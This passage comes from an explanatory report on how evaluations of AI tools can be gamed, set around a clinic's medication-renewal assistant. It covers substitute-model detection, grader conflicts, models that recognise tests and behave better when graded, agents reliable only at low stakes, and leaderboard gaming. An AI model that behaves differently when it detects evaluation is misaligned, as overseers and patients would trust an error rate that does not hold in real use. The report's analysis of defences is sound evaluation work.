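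#### Detecting a substitute

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for anyone who has a copy of the advertised model. The tester sends ordinary questions to the service, then uses the copy to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, which can make all its answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test corrects for any shift across the whole batch and counts the answers that still stand out.

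The researchers simulated services that replaced 10% of their answers. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test detected the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But when one service substituted the previous release of the same model, the test detected it at most 7% of the time at that service's usual settings, even when the old release supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious gap because an older release is an obvious choice for a substitute.

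The clinic could use this test on the laboratory's assistant only if the laboratory released the model's weights (its trained parameters). *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. The tester sends 800 very short requests, records the pattern of replies, and repeats this later to see whether the pattern has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method meant to make such monitoring cheaper by looking only at the first word or word fragment of each reply. These methods can show that something has changed, but not whether the change has made renewals less accurate.

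A change in a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has cheated. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses models whose behaviour drifts while they keep the same name and the provider considers them the same.

A provider that wants to cheat can also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a determined provider. They considered secure hardware the strongest protection, because it lets users verify which model is running. In their test, it slowed output by less than 3% when the service was busy, but the provider has to agree to install it.

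The register has a simpler protection against version substitution if it samples real decisions. Its graders judge the answer the patient or doctor received, so a substitute's mistakes count too. The entry might name the wrong version, but its error rate would still be right for the service as sold.

### Influencing the grader

Graders who depend on a firm for work can help it without lying, by counting arguable decisions as right. Suppose that, of 1,000 renewals, 930 are clearly right, 20 are clearly wrong and 50 are arguable. A strict grader would report 93% accuracy, and a lenient one 98%. A firm that can choose between them has a reason to hire the lenient one, and graders who expect this have a reason to be lenient. The concern applies to Utah's first results, since Doctronic's own physicians graded them.

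Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency such as Moody's to grade how likely it is to repay. The company can ask several agencies what grade they expect to give and hire the most generous. Investors rely on the grade but don't choose the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top grade to large numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. Of the mortgage securities that got Moody's top grade in 2006, 83% later lost it, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country, so the fees were not the only cause.

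American rules now require registered credit rating agencies to publish statistics on their own performance. For each type of bond, an agency must take all the ratings it had in force one, three and ten years earlier and report what share in each grade kept its rating, moved to another grade or defaulted. It must also report how many ratings it withdrew, so readers can see whether many bonds left the count early. Investors can then check whether top-rated bonds defaulted less often than the rest.

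The register could publish similar figures on its graders, such as how often a second grader overturned each one's verdicts. If one grader approved 98% of renewals and the others approved 93% of similar cases, someone should find out why. But such figures take time to collect. In 2006 nobody could have known the ten-year default rate of a security that banks had just invented. Having the register choose and pay the graders is safer because it removes the conflict of interest from the start.

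The tool itself can also influence graders. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were easier to talk out of a correct answer when the assistant had a run of right answers behind it. Graders should therefore write down their own decision before they read the tool's explanation.

### Behaving better when graded

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

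Some AI models released in 2026 show signs of recognising tests, such as writing in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial. This makes good test results weaker evidence of how a model will act in real use, though it does not prove that the model would act differently there. Developers may not have intended their models to recognise tests. Suppose a renewals tool is wrong on 1% of charts that it recognises as invented and 4% of real ones. Reviewers who use only invented charts will report an error rate of about 1%, however many they grade.

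Sampling real decisions should reveal the higher rate. If the register draws its sample after the tool has acted, nothing in a patient's request can show whether anyone will grade the decision. The register can also compare results on invented and real charts. A large gap would be a warning, although the real patients might just have been harder cases.

Grading samples of real decisions doesn't rule out gaming. If only 12 of a firm's 100 clinics send their logs to the register, the tool might recognise those clinics from the format of their charts. If a tool behaves well because any decision might be graded, its record provides little evidence of what it would do if the grading stopped. Real samples also contain few rare emergencies, so reviewers still need invented ones, which may be the easiest for the tool to recognise. Reviewers can make the invented cases harder to spot by mixing them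 with ordinary requests in the clinic's own format.

### Being reliable only when little is at stake

An online seller can build a perfect record by delivering 200 cheap items, then take payment for an expensive one and disappear. Suppose the record is worth $500 in future profit. A seller who fails to deliver a $10 item gains at most $10 and loses $500, so even a dishonest seller will deliver it. But when a customer pays $5,000, the same seller can keep the money and gain ten times what the record is worth.

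A clean record on small sales may therefore be no evidence of how a seller will handle large ones. Suppose buyers think 90% of sellers are honest and 10% are waiting for a big sale. Both kinds deliver all 200 cheap items, so the chance that a seller with this record is honest is still 90%. If the dishonest sellers also cheated on 1% of small sales, only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of them would have a clean record after 200. The chance that a seller with a clean record was honest would be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.13), or about 99%. The record is good evidence only against faults that would have shown up while the stakes were small.

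The small firm could build its record on vitamins and then use it to sell the tool for blood thinners. Even if it did so in good faith, neither the firm nor the buyer would know how the tool handled dangerous drugs. Similarly, an AI agent that behaved well with small purchases could behave differently once it controlled a company's bank account.

The register's separate results for each group of medicines would show the gap. Clinics can also give a tool more responsibility in steps. A doctor should keep checking the decisions where a mistake could be fatal, even after a long clean record on other drugs. Clinics can also ask the firm for a deposit or insurance worth more than it could gain by cutting corners. Even with all these measures, a tool could still behave unexpectedly when it is next given more responsibility.

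### Whether reputation and benchmarks are harder to game

A reputation is somewhat harder to game because it has no single score to inflate and builds up over years from many sources. But a company can publicise its successes and stay quiet about its failures, and nobody publishes how many of its products worked or failed. Reputations also depend partly on benchmark ranks, which developers can game with many of the same methods.

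*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated LMArena, then better known as Chatbot Arena, using records of 2 million votes on 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

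The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to see what repeated attempts could achieve. It scored 1069 points once and 1052 the other time, with four other models ranked in between. A 17-point lead is small, equivalent to winning about 52% of votes. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received a combined 30%. When the researchers increased the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so a developer could move up this kind of ranking without making its model much better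 at anything else.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators said that any developer could test several versions, and that larger laboratories submitted more because they built more. They pointed out that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margins of error. They also said that the benchmark in the training experiment used an AI judge instead of human voters. The researchers also had a stake in the dispute, since several worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

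The main disagreement is about how much a developer gains by picking its best result. Singh and colleagues' simulations are hard to rely on because they put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place, but only about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena said the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that luck in the voting would give the best of 27 versions an extra 45 points, but the typical model in its sample had only 163 votes. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so with 3,000 votes the gain would be about 45 × √(163 ÷ 3,000), or 10 points. LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck therefore seems about right, despite the 45-point figure.

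But luck is only part of the advantage. If the 27 versions really differ, a developer can pick the one that voters like best, and new votes will confirm its high score. Voters may like it for its friendly tone, which would not help the clinic. Willison also objected that the operators' first response had not addressed the central point, which was that developers could withdraw the other versions without anyone seeing their scores.

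The operators did change their rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score stayed "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. By April 2026, any model tested anonymously kept a preliminary score until it had enough new votes. New votes correct well for lucky scores, but developers may still test several versions and privately receive the results for unreleased models. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score and limit the number of private versions.

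Many models are ranked too closely for the public to tell whether a developer gained its place by testing several versions and publishing the best one. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the gap was small enough to be due to chance even if the developer had tried only one version. Among the other three, they calculated that the third-place model's lead would no longer be statistically significant if its developer had privately tried three versions.

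Benchmarks are no harder to game than a track record, and some ways of gaming them are easier because developers can train on the fixed questions. Reputation is harder to change quickly, but buyers have no good way to check whether it rests on selective reporting. The operator of a register can at least require developers to report all their results, and can choose the cases and graders.

| Method | Main defences | What remains exposed |
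|---|---|---|
| Dropping hard cases | Count every request; separate results by difficulty; follow patients the tool turned away | Difficulty that the register's data do not show |
| Publishing the best trial | Announce trials in advance; publish them all; score the chosen version on new cases | Extra help that the firm gives only during the trial |
| Serving another version | Grade real answers; test for changes; use secure hardware | Similar models, small changes and providers that recognise tests |
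| Influencing the grader | Let the register choose graders and pay a fixed fee; grade some cases twice | Habits and blind spots that graders share |
| Behaving better when graded | Sample real decisions afterwards; hide invented cases among them | Rare situations, and behaviour after grading stops |
| Being reliable only when little is at stake | Separate results by risk; increase responsibility in steps; require insurance | The first decisions at each higher level |
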